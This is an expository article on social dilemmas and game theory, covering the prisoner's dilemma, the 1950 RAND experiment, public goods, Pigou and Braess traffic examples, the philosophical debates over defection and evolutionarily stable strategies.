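# Social dilemmas and strategy updating: why rational play can leave everyone worse off, and what evolutionary game theory adds

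## Games, equilibria and update rules: the terms explained

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Social dilemmas, among its best-known problems, are games in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all of them prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. Cooperating means choosing the action that is better for the group, and defecting means choosing the one that is better for oneself. Fishing crews that share a stock face such a game if each crew lands more by ignoring its quota, but all of them land less when every crew does so. The two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma. Roth (1993) notes in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that researchers have used it as a metaphor for anything from arms races to the funding of public goods.

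Theorists study these games in two ways. In the older approach, they work out what players who reason about their own interests would do. In evolutionary game theory, they work out which behaviour becomes common in a population whose members keep or change their behaviour by some rule, often a crude one such as copying whoever is doing well. Both approaches use the same few definitions, which can be explained with one small game.

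### The donation game

In the donation game, each of two players chooses whether to give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to themselves. Giving the benefit is called cooperation, and declining to give it is called defection. In this example, b is 3 and c is 1. The players, Row and Column, choose at the same time and cannot make binding agreements. Each cell of the table lists Row's payoff first.

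| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both players cooperate, each receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. If both defect, neither gains or loses anything. Later sections use the same game and numbers.

A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. It need not represent money or even self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that players who each pursue some unselfish goal can face the same dilemma as selfish players. If Row enjoys helping Column, Row's payoffs should include that enjoyment, and if it is great enough, the game is no longer a social dilemma.

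A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defection is therefore Row's best response in either case, which makes it a dominant strategy, meaning one that gives a higher payoff than any alternative whatever the others do. The game is symmetric, so defection is also dominant for Column.

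A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. We can find it here by checking each cell. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 1 by switching to defection. Where only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 by switching. From mutual defection, a player who switched alone would drop from 0 to −1, so this is the game's only equilibrium. It is also Pareto-inferior, meaning that another possible outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Under mutual cooperation, both players would have 2 instead of 0. None of the other three outcomes is Pareto-inferior. Moving from lone defection to mutual cooperation, for example, would leave the defector worse off by 1. These definitions alone do not settle whether rational players will defect, which requires an argument with further premises.

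Dominance and equilibrium are easy to confuse because they pick out the same outcome in the donation game. They can differ in other games. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each gets 2 if both choose A and 1 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who changes alone still gets 1. But B is not a dominant strategy, because a player does better with A when the other chooses A. An equilibrium is an outcome where no player gains by changing alone, and a game can have several, some worse than others.

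Most authors write the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma as letters. T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker's" payoff to a lone cooperator. In the donation game T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, so here they are 3, 2, 0 and −1. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many authors also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players who meet repeatedly cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, taking turns would earn each player an average of 1 a round, compared with 2 from cooperating.

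In the donation game, defecting gains a player exactly c, here 1, whether the other player cooperates or not (T − R = P − S). This keeps the arithmetic simple, but many prisoner's dilemmas lack this property, so results for the donation game may not carry over to them.

Ordinary trade can have this structure too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide separately whether to hand over their cap. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both hand over their caps, each ends up with 3, and if neither does, each ends up with 1. If only one does, the giver ends up with 0 and the other with 4. These are the donation game's payoffs with 1 added to each, so their ranking is the same.

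### The experiment of 1950 and the prisoners' story

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute concerned with military strategy, tested whether people playing such a game would learn to reach the Nash equilibrium. Two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, played one hundred rounds against each other for pennies and communicated only through their choices.

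The payoffs differed between the two players. Mutual cooperation paid Row half a penny and Column a penny, while mutual defection paid Row nothing and Column half a penny. If only one player defected, the defector earned one penny as Row or two as Column, and the cooperator lost a penny in either role. Defection was the dominant strategy for both players, but a hundred rounds of mutual defection would have earned Row nothing and Column $0.50, compared with $0.50 and $1.00 for a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation.

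They did neither: Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow*, counts 60 rounds of mutual cooperation and only 14 at the equilibrium. Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times, according to Stanford course material titled *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, so Row cooperated alone in 8 rounds and Column alone in 18. These counts give the earnings of $0.40 and $0.65 that Roth reports.

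| Row | Column | Rounds | Row's earnings (pennies) | Column's earnings (pennies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| cooperates | defects | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| defects | cooperates | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| defects | defects | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **40** | **65** |

The notes the players kept during the game help explain the 18 rounds in which Row alone defected. Row resented earning less than Column and defected every so often. Column defected on the next move in response, and wrote of Row, "He's a shady character". Both worried about the last few rounds, when there would be no time for retaliation. They both cooperated from round 83 to round 98, then Row defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

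Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that the Nash equilibrium is a poor prediction of what people do, and preferred a principle of splitting the difference. John Nash disagreed, and Flood printed his objection in the report and again in the journal version, *Some Experimental Games* (1958). Nash argued that the two men had played one long game rather than a hundred separate ones. In that long game, he wrote, "a strategy is a complete program of action", including reactions to the other player. Constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium. But Nash described another strategy, now called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round. Two players who both follow it are very nearly at equilibrium over a hundred rounds, and exactly at equilibrium if the game has no fixed end and they care enough about the future.

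Nash also thought the players had cooperated too little, commenting, "One would have thought them more rational." Together they earned $1.05 of a possible $1.50.

One pair of colleagues playing for pennies cannot show how people in general behave, and because the stakes were unequal, a quarrel over fair shares got mixed up with the dilemma itself. Nash raised a more basic objection about which game the experiment tested. He proposed rotating the opponents and telling nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over, which would have prevented players from responding to earlier rounds.

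A few months later, the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In the usual telling, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Staying silent is the cooperative action because cooperation here means cooperating with the other prisoner, not with the police.

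Tucker's handout was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", according to Rasmusen (2005), who learned of it from Tucker by letter and lists it as unpublished notes of May 1950. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Credit for discovering the game is unclear. One of the six examples in Nash's 1950 dissertation has the same structure but gets no special emphasis, and Raiffa was working on the game at about the same time. Raiffa thought economists had probably known for a long time that individually dominant choices can be jointly wasteful.

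### From two reasoners to a population

Alchian and Williams could think about the game and about each other. Classical game theory assumes that players do this perfectly. They know what they want, reason without error, and know that the others do too. Szabó and Fáth observe in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review written for physicists, that such players can work out the equilibrium and play it at once, so the theory can leave out how players reach it.

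Evolutionary game theory replaces the two reasoners with a population. Its founding example predates game theory. In 1930 the biologist R. A. Fisher asked why so many species have about as many males as females, even where most males never mate. He answered that the rarer sex has the advantage. When males are scarce, the average male leaves more descendants, so parents who tend to produce sons have more grandchildren, and males become more common until the advantage is gone. As in any game, the payoff to producing sons depends on what the rest of the population does, though no animal reasons about it. John Maynard Smith and George Price worked out the general theory for animal conflict in the 1970s.

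In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is something an individual carries, such as an inherited trait or a habit, and theorists track the share of the population that carries it. If 60 players in 100 cooperate, the state of the population is 0.6. A payoff measures how well a strategy reproduces, through offspring in biology and usually through copying among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes cultural evolution as a change in beliefs and norms over time.

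A strategy that is a Nash equilibrium for two reasoning players can still be replaced in a population. In the earlier game, where two players get 2 each if both choose A and 1 each otherwise, both playing B is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose everyone in a population plays B and one player switches to A by accident. That player still earns 1, the same as everyone else, so nothing removes the newcomer. If a second A-player appears and the two meet, they earn 2 each, which is more than the population average, so A spreads and may take over.

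Maynard Smith and Price therefore looked for a stricter condition than equilibrium. They called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everybody follows it, a small group of newcomers with another strategy cannot spread. This condition doesn't specify how strategies spread. The alternative is to model that process over time, for instance with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. The two methods do not always agree. Some processes even preserve strictly dominated strategies, which earn a lower payoff than some other strategy whatever the other players do. Cooperation in the donation game is strictly dominated, so whether it survives in a population depends on the process.

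The process depends on what each individual does. Szabó and Fáth list what a rule of behaviour has to specify: how much of the past a player takes into account, how far ahead it looks, where it searches for alternatives and how it switches to more successful ones. An update rule mainly covers the last of these. It determines whether a player keeps or changes its strategy, given its own payoff or those of others. *Seventy-five years later, the prisoner's dilemma narrative continues to impart new wisdom* (2026) attributes the revival of research on the game over the past two decades to methods from physics, where researchers were used to deriving the behaviour of a large system from rules for its parts.

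### Three senses of "change"

Suppose that Ann plays the donation game with the same partner for many rounds and follows grim trigger. She cooperates until the partner defects in round five, then defects in round six. Her action has changed but her strategy has not, because grim trigger prescribes defection once the partner has defected. An observer cannot always infer strategies from actions, since two players who both follow grim trigger cooperate in every round, and so do two players who would cooperate no matter what. The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. A game of two rounds allows eight (two opening moves, and two possible replies to each of the partner's two openings), and a game of three rounds allows 128.

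Ann changes her strategy if she drops grim trigger and decides to defect from the first round with every future partner. If she does this because she saw a neighbour earn more that way, she is following an update rule of copying a more successful neighbour, and the rule stays the same. She changes her update rule if she stops copying neighbours and decides to keep any strategy that gives her a payoff of at least 1 per round. Her strategy may stay the same when she makes that change.

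The same game with the same first round can end in everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, depending on the update rule. Suppose Ann and Ben play one round of the donation game and both cooperate, earning 2 each. Carl cooperates with Dora, who defects, so Carl gets −1 and Dora gets 3. If all four then copy the highest earner, Dora, everyone defects from then on and earns 0. Suppose instead that each player keeps a strategy that earned at least 1 and switches otherwise. Only Carl switches after the first round. With the same partners, Carl and Dora both defect in the second round and get 0, so both switch to cooperation, and all four earn 2 in every later round. This example has only four people in fixed pairs, so it doesn't support a general claim, and other rules or new partners each round could give different results.

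In many population models, each encounter lasts a single round and a strategy is just an action. A "cooperator" is a player whose current strategy is to cooperate, and changing strategy is the same as changing action. In repeated games, strategies and actions differ, and some rules can be either strategies or update rules. Win-stay, lose-shift means repeating the last action after a good payoff and changing it after a bad one. It is a strategy when a player follows it from round to round within one long game, and other players can copy it or abandon it. In the second version of the toy case, where no higher-level rule determines whether players keep it, it is the update rule.

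## Why rational players defect, and how far the argument holds

Most everyday social dilemmas involve more than two people, so a definition has to cover groups. In one of the first exact definitions, Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, required that defection be a dominant strategy for every member and that all be better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

Both conditions compare payoffs for the same person, so nobody has to weigh one person's convenience against another's health. In one of Dawes's examples, officials in Eugene, Oregon, asked residents to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. One more car made a negligible difference to the air, so each resident was better off driving. Yet all of them were worse off when everyone drove than if everyone had walked or cycled.

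### The public goods game

Economists often study group dilemmas with the public goods game. Suppose four players each start with 10 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four players, including those who put nothing in. So a contribution of 10 tokens becomes 16, and each player gets 4.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
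|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

Keeping the tokens pays 6 more in every row, so the game meets Dawes's first condition. It also meets the second, because everyone gets 16 if all contribute and 10 if nobody does. With n players and a multiplier of m, a contributor gets back m/n of each token. The first condition therefore holds if m is less than n, and the second if m is more than 1. With four players and a multiplier of 5, a contributor would get back 1.25 tokens for each token contributed, so contributing would be profitable.

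The temptation to defect grows with the size of the group. With eight players and the same multiplier, a contributor gets back only 2 of their 10 tokens and so loses 8 instead of 6, although full cooperation still pays everyone 16. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to this model of public goods. If each further contribution adds less value than the one before, as a tenth streetlight adds less than the first, the temptation also grows as more people contribute.

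Some group problems that resemble dilemmas fail Dawes's first condition. Suppose 25 people all favour a proposal that needs 13 votes, and voting is a small nuisance. A supporter does better to stay at home if fewer than 12 others vote, since the proposal fails anyway, or if more than 12 do, since it passes anyway. But if exactly 12 others vote, the supporter does better to vote, so staying at home is not a dominant strategy. There is an equilibrium in which exactly 13 people vote. In a large election, however, hardly anyone can tell whether their vote will be decisive, and a voter who can't tell faces something very close to a social dilemma.

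### The stag hunt and the snowdrift game

Two other games are often mistaken for the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the snowdrift game, also known as chicken, a drift blocks the road for two drivers. Getting through is worth 3 to each driver. The work of clearing the drift reduces a driver's payoff by 1 if he shovels alone, and the two split that loss if both shovel. The table gives one player's payoffs.

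| | Donation game | Stag hunt | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Player cooperates alone | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Player defects alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Best response to a cooperator | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Best response to a defector | defect | defect | cooperate |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and a worse one in which both hunt hare. Neither hunter gains by betraying a partner who turns up for the stag, so the only difficulty is trust. A hunter who goes for the stag gets 4 if the partner comes too and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3, so a hunter should choose stag only if the chance of the partner coming is above 3/4. A hunter who treats both possibilities as equally likely will hunt hare, which is why game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant.

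In the snowdrift game, each driver does best to do the opposite of the other. In two equilibria, one driver shovels and the other waits, and each driver prefers the one in which the other shovels. If they cannot settle who shovels, they can each shovel with probability 0.8, which is also an equilibrium. Each then earns 2.4 on average, and neither shovels one time in 25.

Reassurance is enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt, where a hunter who sees the other set out will follow. It is not enough in the donation game, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains 1 by defecting.

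### How much selfish choice can cost

In the donation game, two players who both defect lose the entire possible gain. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described a traffic problem that lets us measure such losses more generally. Many drivers travel between two towns by either of two roads. The wide road takes an hour however many people use it. The narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do and an hour if they all do. Because the narrow road is faster as long as anyone is on the wide one, all the drivers take it and spend an hour on the journey.

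If a planner sent half the drivers by each road, those on the wide road would still take an hour, but the others would take half an hour, so the average would fall from an hour to 45 minutes. No other split does better. If x is the share of drivers on the other road, the average time in hours is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest when x is 1/2.

Pigou's example does not quite meet Dawes's definition of a social dilemma. The narrow road is only weakly dominant, meaning that it is never slower than the wide road and sometimes faster. Drivers also wouldn't gain if they all took the wide road, because the trip would still take an hour. But the selfish outcome is Pareto-inferior, because the planner's split saves time for half the drivers and delays nobody. If the two halves swapped roads every day, every driver would average 45 minutes.

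In *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2007) divides the average cost of the selfish outcome by the lowest possible average cost. The ratio here is 4/3. Roughgarden proves that it is never higher in any network, whatever its size or layout, where travel times are constant or rise in a straight line with traffic. There is no such limit when congestion is sharper. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers would still spend an hour each, but the best split would send about 79% of them by the narrow road and cut the average to 17 minutes.

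An extra road can make every driver worse off, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. Suppose two routes each consist of a congested stretch, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and a long stretch, which always takes an hour. The congested stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. Drivers split evenly and take an hour and a half. Then the authorities build a very fast link between the midpoints, which lets drivers use both congested stretches and avoid both long ones. This new route is never slower than the old ones, so everyone takes it, and the journey now takes two hours, half an hour longer than it did without the link.

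### The argument for defection

The argument that rational players will defect in the donation game has four premises.

1. The payoffs include everything that the players care about.
2. A player's choice neither affects the other's choice nor gives any indication of it.
3. The players meet only once and cannot make binding agreements.
4. A rational player never chooses an option if another pays more whatever the other player does.

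Given the first three premises, only the payoff table matters to Row. Column will either cooperate or defect, Row's choice doesn't affect which, and Row's payoff is 1 higher from defecting in both cases. By the fourth premise, Row defects. Column is in the same position and defects too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player needs to know only their own payoffs to conclude that they should defect, so Row doesn't need to know what Column wants or whether Column is rational. Mintoff, in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation*, applies the same reasoning to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which two people without a government each decide whether to give up the right to use force. Each does better to keep that right whatever the other does, although both would prefer a calm peace to a balance of terror.

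The game theorist Ken Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the game trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious, and asks why some scholars "feel such a deep need to deny the obvious". The argument is valid, but it applies only when its premises hold, and each of them can be false, or at least open to dispute.

### Concern for others

Dawes observes that few people would take $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend if both could have $498 instead. People also vote, give money to public television and refrain from robbing banks even when they could get away with it. In each case they give up a larger material payoff because they care about something else, such as another person's welfare, a social norm or their own conscience.

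Players who care enough about each other's payoffs do better by cooperating. Suppose that Row values each unit of Column's payoff at a fraction a of a unit of Row's own. When Row cooperates, Row loses 1 and Column gains 3, which is worth 3a to Row, so Row gains by cooperating if a is more than 1/3, or c/b in general. If a is 1/2, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting when Column cooperates, and 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting when Column defects, so cooperation is the dominant strategy. In the public goods game above, a contributor loses 6 and the other three gain 12 between them, so contributing is worthwhile for anyone who values the others' tokens at more than half of their own.

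If Row cares enough about the other player, the same reasoning that led to defection leads Row to cooperate, so concern for others does not refute the argument. Whether a dilemma in money is also a dilemma in the players' own payoffs depends on how much they care about each other, which cannot be determined from theory.

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, thinks that most people will often make small sacrifices for strangers but very few will regularly make large ones. He accepts that somewhat more than half of experimental subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. But he cites two surveys of public goods experiments as showing that 90% of subjects ended up contributing nothing after practising against new opponents. A theorist who inferred the players' concern for others from their first choices would therefore mispredict their later ones.

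Another possible explanation for the decline fits an earlier hypothesis by Dawes, that people cooperate only if they have moral or altruistic reasons to do so and some grounds for believing that others will not defect. Such players would stop contributing when they saw others keep their tokens, even if they cared about the group as much as before.

Theorists can also make the first premise true by definition. As Binmore points out, they can describe any consistent behaviour as the pursuit of some set of payoffs. If they adjust the payoffs to match whatever people did, anyone who cooperated was never in a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument predicts nothing. To avoid this, they have to fix the payoffs in advance and test them on choices they have not yet seen.

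### Players who reason alike

In a 1983 magazine column, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter challenged the second premise, which seems harmless when two players sit in separate rooms. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) describes a trial in which twenty of his friends each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Universal cooperation would have paid each player $57, and universal defection $19.

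Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate. He reasoned that if the problem has a rational answer, every rational player will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect. Each prefers the $57 from mutual cooperation to the $19 from mutual defection, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called players who reason this way, and who rely on one another to do so, superrational.

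Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, which gave the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. Some of the cooperators had other reasons for their choice. One did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector, and another had tossed a coin.

Binmore compares such arguments to a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" His silent answer was "I am not everybody; I am just me." Elsewhere he calls the argument the Symmetry Fallacy and attributes it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

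The objection is that correlation is not influence. Suppose that Row and Column think so much alike that they make the same choice with probability r. Row's expected payoff is then 3r − 1 from cooperating and 3(1 − r) from defecting, so cooperating looks better if r is more than 2/3. But this calculation treats Row's choice as evidence of what Column has done. If Column's answer is already in a sealed envelope, Row can't change it, and Row gets 1 more by defecting whichever choice Column made.

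Hofstadter knew this objection and denied that his argument involved any strange causation. A child who corrects a mistake in a sum then expects the other children's envelopes to contain the corrected number, even though the correction did not change what is in them. In the same way, he argued, a player who is about to defect for what seems a compelling reason should expect the others to have found it compelling too.

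The dispute is about how to calculate the value of an action. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that one takes the action, and it favours cooperation if r is high enough. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and it favours defection at any r. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The philosopher David Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same, and philosophers still disagree about both.

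A separate objection concerns the step from "everyone will reach the same answer" to "the answer is to cooperate". Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, considers players who know that they are all rational and can follow every step of one another's reasoning. If each had only one rational strategy, each could predict what the other would do, and each strategy would have to be a best response to the other. A unique rational solution must therefore be a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the donation game, so if everyone reaches the same answer in this way, that answer is to defect.

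Hofstadter would reply that a player cannot assume the other's answer stays the same while their own changes, which is again the disagreement about evidence and causes. For someone who accepts evidential reasoning, the choice then depends on how alike people are. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is the better choice only if a player has a chance of more than 5/7 (about 71%) of making the same choice as each opponent. In his own trial, only 106 of the 190 pairs of friends (56%) matched, and people who chose independently but defected at the same rate would have matched about as often.

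So thinking alike gives most people little reason to cooperate in a single game, but it can still matter if it affects whom they meet. If cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment, they can do better than defectors even if no one's choice influences anyone else's.

### Agreements and repeated play

If Row and Column could sign an enforceable contract to cooperate, both would gain by signing it. Without one, moving in turn does not help either. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other with the harvest, but the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return once the first harvest is in, so he gives none, and both lose their crops.

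Governments can enforce cooperation with fines. In the public goods game, a fine of more than 6 tokens for keeping one's endowment would make contributing the best choice. But each player earns only 6 tokens more when everyone cooperates than when no one does, so if policing costs more than that per player, they would be better off without it. Dawes gives the example of a collective farm where part of each worker's output pays for a policeman who could otherwise be farming but instead stops the workers from selling produce privately.

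Players who expect to meet again can enforce cooperation themselves. Suppose that after each round of the donation game there is a probability δ of another round, and that both players follow grim trigger, cooperating until the other defects and defecting ever after. Each then earns b − c in every round that takes place. The expected total is

(b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (b − c) / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns b in this round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if

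(b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the chance of another round must be at least 1/3 for cooperating to do as well as defecting. If the chance is 1/2, the players can expect two rounds and a total of 4 each from cooperating, compared with 3 from defecting at once. If it is 1/4, they can expect only 1.33 rounds and a total of 2.67 each, so defecting is better.

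Waiting to defect later does not help either, because the prospects are the same at the start of every round. The threat is credible because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate again. The same calculation works if the game is certain to continue but the players care less about later rounds. In that case δ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now.

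Groups can use the same threat. In the four-player public goods game, compared with a round in which no one cooperates, each player earns 6 more if everyone cooperates, and a lone defector earns 12 more, but only for one round. The threat therefore deters defection only if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. Players must also be able to detect defection, and the punishment falls on the three who contributed as well as on the one who did not.

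The case for cooperating in a repeated game fails if both players know which round is last. In that round they have no future to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there as well, and so on back to the first. Few people behave like this in long games. In the 1950 experiment, Alchian and Williams kept cooperating until almost the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the backward argument requires Row, even after fifty rounds of cooperation, to be certain that Column will defect in the next round because defecting is rational. If Row thinks there is even a small chance that Column will keep returning cooperation for cooperation, both can rationally cooperate until near the end.

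Repetition makes cooperation a possible outcome for rational players, but not the only one. Permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium however likely another round is, and there are many equilibria between that and full cooperation. For example, two players could cooperate only in odd-numbered rounds and punish any departure from that pattern with permanent defection. They would earn an average of 1 a round, and neither would gain by deviating as long as the chance of another round was at least 0.58.

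Equilibria can also be unfair. Suppose that Row cooperates in every round while Column defects in every third one, and that both defect permanently if either breaks this pattern. Row averages 1 per round and Column 2.33. If another round is likely enough, Row does better to accept the pattern than to break it, because permanent defection gives Row 0 per round.

The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if another round is likely enough, players can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, provided each player gets more than they would from mutual defection. There are therefore very many equilibria, and the theorem gives rational players no way to settle on one.

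Binmore thinks that social norms do this job, and that people apply them even in experiments where they do not fit. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game among the Orma of East Africa, her research assistants immediately recognised it as the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for things like schools. The Orma contributed generously. Villagers are penalised for giving nothing to a harambee, while players in the experiment were not, but Ensminger suggested that the resemblance might have prompted the Orma to behave as they do in the village collections. If so, they were following a good rule for repeated dealings among neighbours, and their generosity is not evidence that people cooperate in games they know to be one-off. The subjects seem to have played just once, so nobody knows whether they would have given less with practice.

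### Keeping to a cooperative plan

The fourth premise is the hardest to deny, since it seems perverse to choose an option that is worse in every case. But the philosopher David Gauthier denied it in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), he treats the poor result two maximisers get as a reason to doubt that maximising is always rational.

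Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate too, and defects against everyone else. Suppose first that everyone can see which kind they are dealing with. Two constrained maximisers then cooperate and get 2 each. A straightforward maximiser gets 0 from everyone, because nobody will cooperate with a known defector. Anyone who could choose between the two would therefore be a constrained maximiser, and Gauthier concluded that it is rational to act as one.

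Constrained maximisation differs from shrewd selfishness. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 1988) illustrates this with a repeated game that has a known last round. Straightforward and constrained maximisers might both cooperate early on, but only a constrained maximiser will cooperate in the last round, if they expect the other player to be one too. Cooperating in that round earns them less than defecting would, but their disposition still benefits them because others let them into profitable arrangements from which they would exclude a straightforward maximiser.

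The argument depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions. Suppose that two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p, that a straightforward maximiser is mistaken for a constrained one with probability q, and that everyone defects otherwise. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward ones in the donation game only if p is more than twice q. If only one in ten is, p must be more than six times q.

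Binmore rejects the idea that people can reliably see each other's intentions, which game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He points out that newspapers regularly report successful deceit. People would do best to look like constrained maximisers and then defect, so they have good reason to learn to fake that disposition. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but still finds that the argument fails if everyone chooses their disposition rationally. It may work for one rational newcomer to a population of people who follow simple rules.

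Computer programs that can read one another's code come closer to real transparency. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote such programs to play the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, an approximation to constrained maximisation, cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. Another also cooperates with copies of itself but defects against unconditional cooperators, and so earns more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some pairs of programs never reach a decision, because each must determine the other's choice before making its own. A program also cannot reconsider once it is running, whereas one of Gauthier's people who has won the other player's trust still has to decide whether to honour it.

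Critics of Gauthier argue that a disposition can benefit someone even when acting on it does not. A reputation for ruthless revenge may keep thieves away, but if a thief comes anyway, taking revenge may harm the avenger and achieve nothing. The revenge is not obviously rational just because it was useful to be vengeful. Similarly, it may be useful for Row to be someone who cooperates, but when Row has to choose, Row still gains 1 by defecting.

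McClennen tries to close this gap with what he calls resolute choice. A resolute person adopts a plan because it promises the best results and then, when the time comes, prefers to carry it out because it is the plan. Gauthier's constrained maximiser turns down the action with the higher payoff, whereas McClennen's resolute player never acts against their preferences at the moment of choice, because the plan has changed what they prefer to do. McClennen insists that the standard is still individual rationality, and that people who know each other to be rational "owe it to themselves" to cooperate, since each does better that way.

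This returns to the first premise. If the payoffs include everything a player cares about, they must include the resolute player's preference for keeping to the plan, and a player who therefore prefers to cooperate is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs cover only outcomes, such as years in prison, the game is still a dilemma, but the fourth premise is not about outcomes alone. McClennen accepts that his players do not maximise their preferences over outcomes considered separately. He claims that it can be rational to let one's preferences depend on one's plans, because people who do so fare better, but acknowledges that most theorists are inclined to argue the opposite.

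## What evolution does to cooperation in a well-mixed population

The argument for defection assumes that players know their payoffs and reason correctly. Cooperation does no better among players who simply copy others if the population is well mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose that a share x of the population cooperates in a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so defectors earn 3x on average and cooperators earn 3x − 1. Defectors earn 1 more whatever x is. If people tend to copy those who earn more, defection spreads, even though nobody has worked out that it is the dominant strategy.

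### Evolutionarily stable strategies

In 1982 Maynard Smith gave an exact definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a small group of newcomers cannot displace. Let π(A|B) be the payoff from playing A against B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, one of these conditions holds:

- π(S|S) > π(M|S), or
- π(S|S) = π(M|S) and π(S|M) > π(M|M).

While newcomers are rare, nearly everyone they meet plays S, so they die out if they do worse against S than S does against itself. If they do equally well, the outcome depends on the rarer encounters with newcomers, and S drives them out only if it does better against them than they do against each other.

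Defection meets the first condition in the donation game. Against a defector, another defector gets 0 and a cooperator gets −1. A newcomer who cooperates with probability p gets −p on average, so occasional cooperation cannot spread either. Cooperation is not stable, because a lone defector among cooperators gets 3 while the cooperators get 2.

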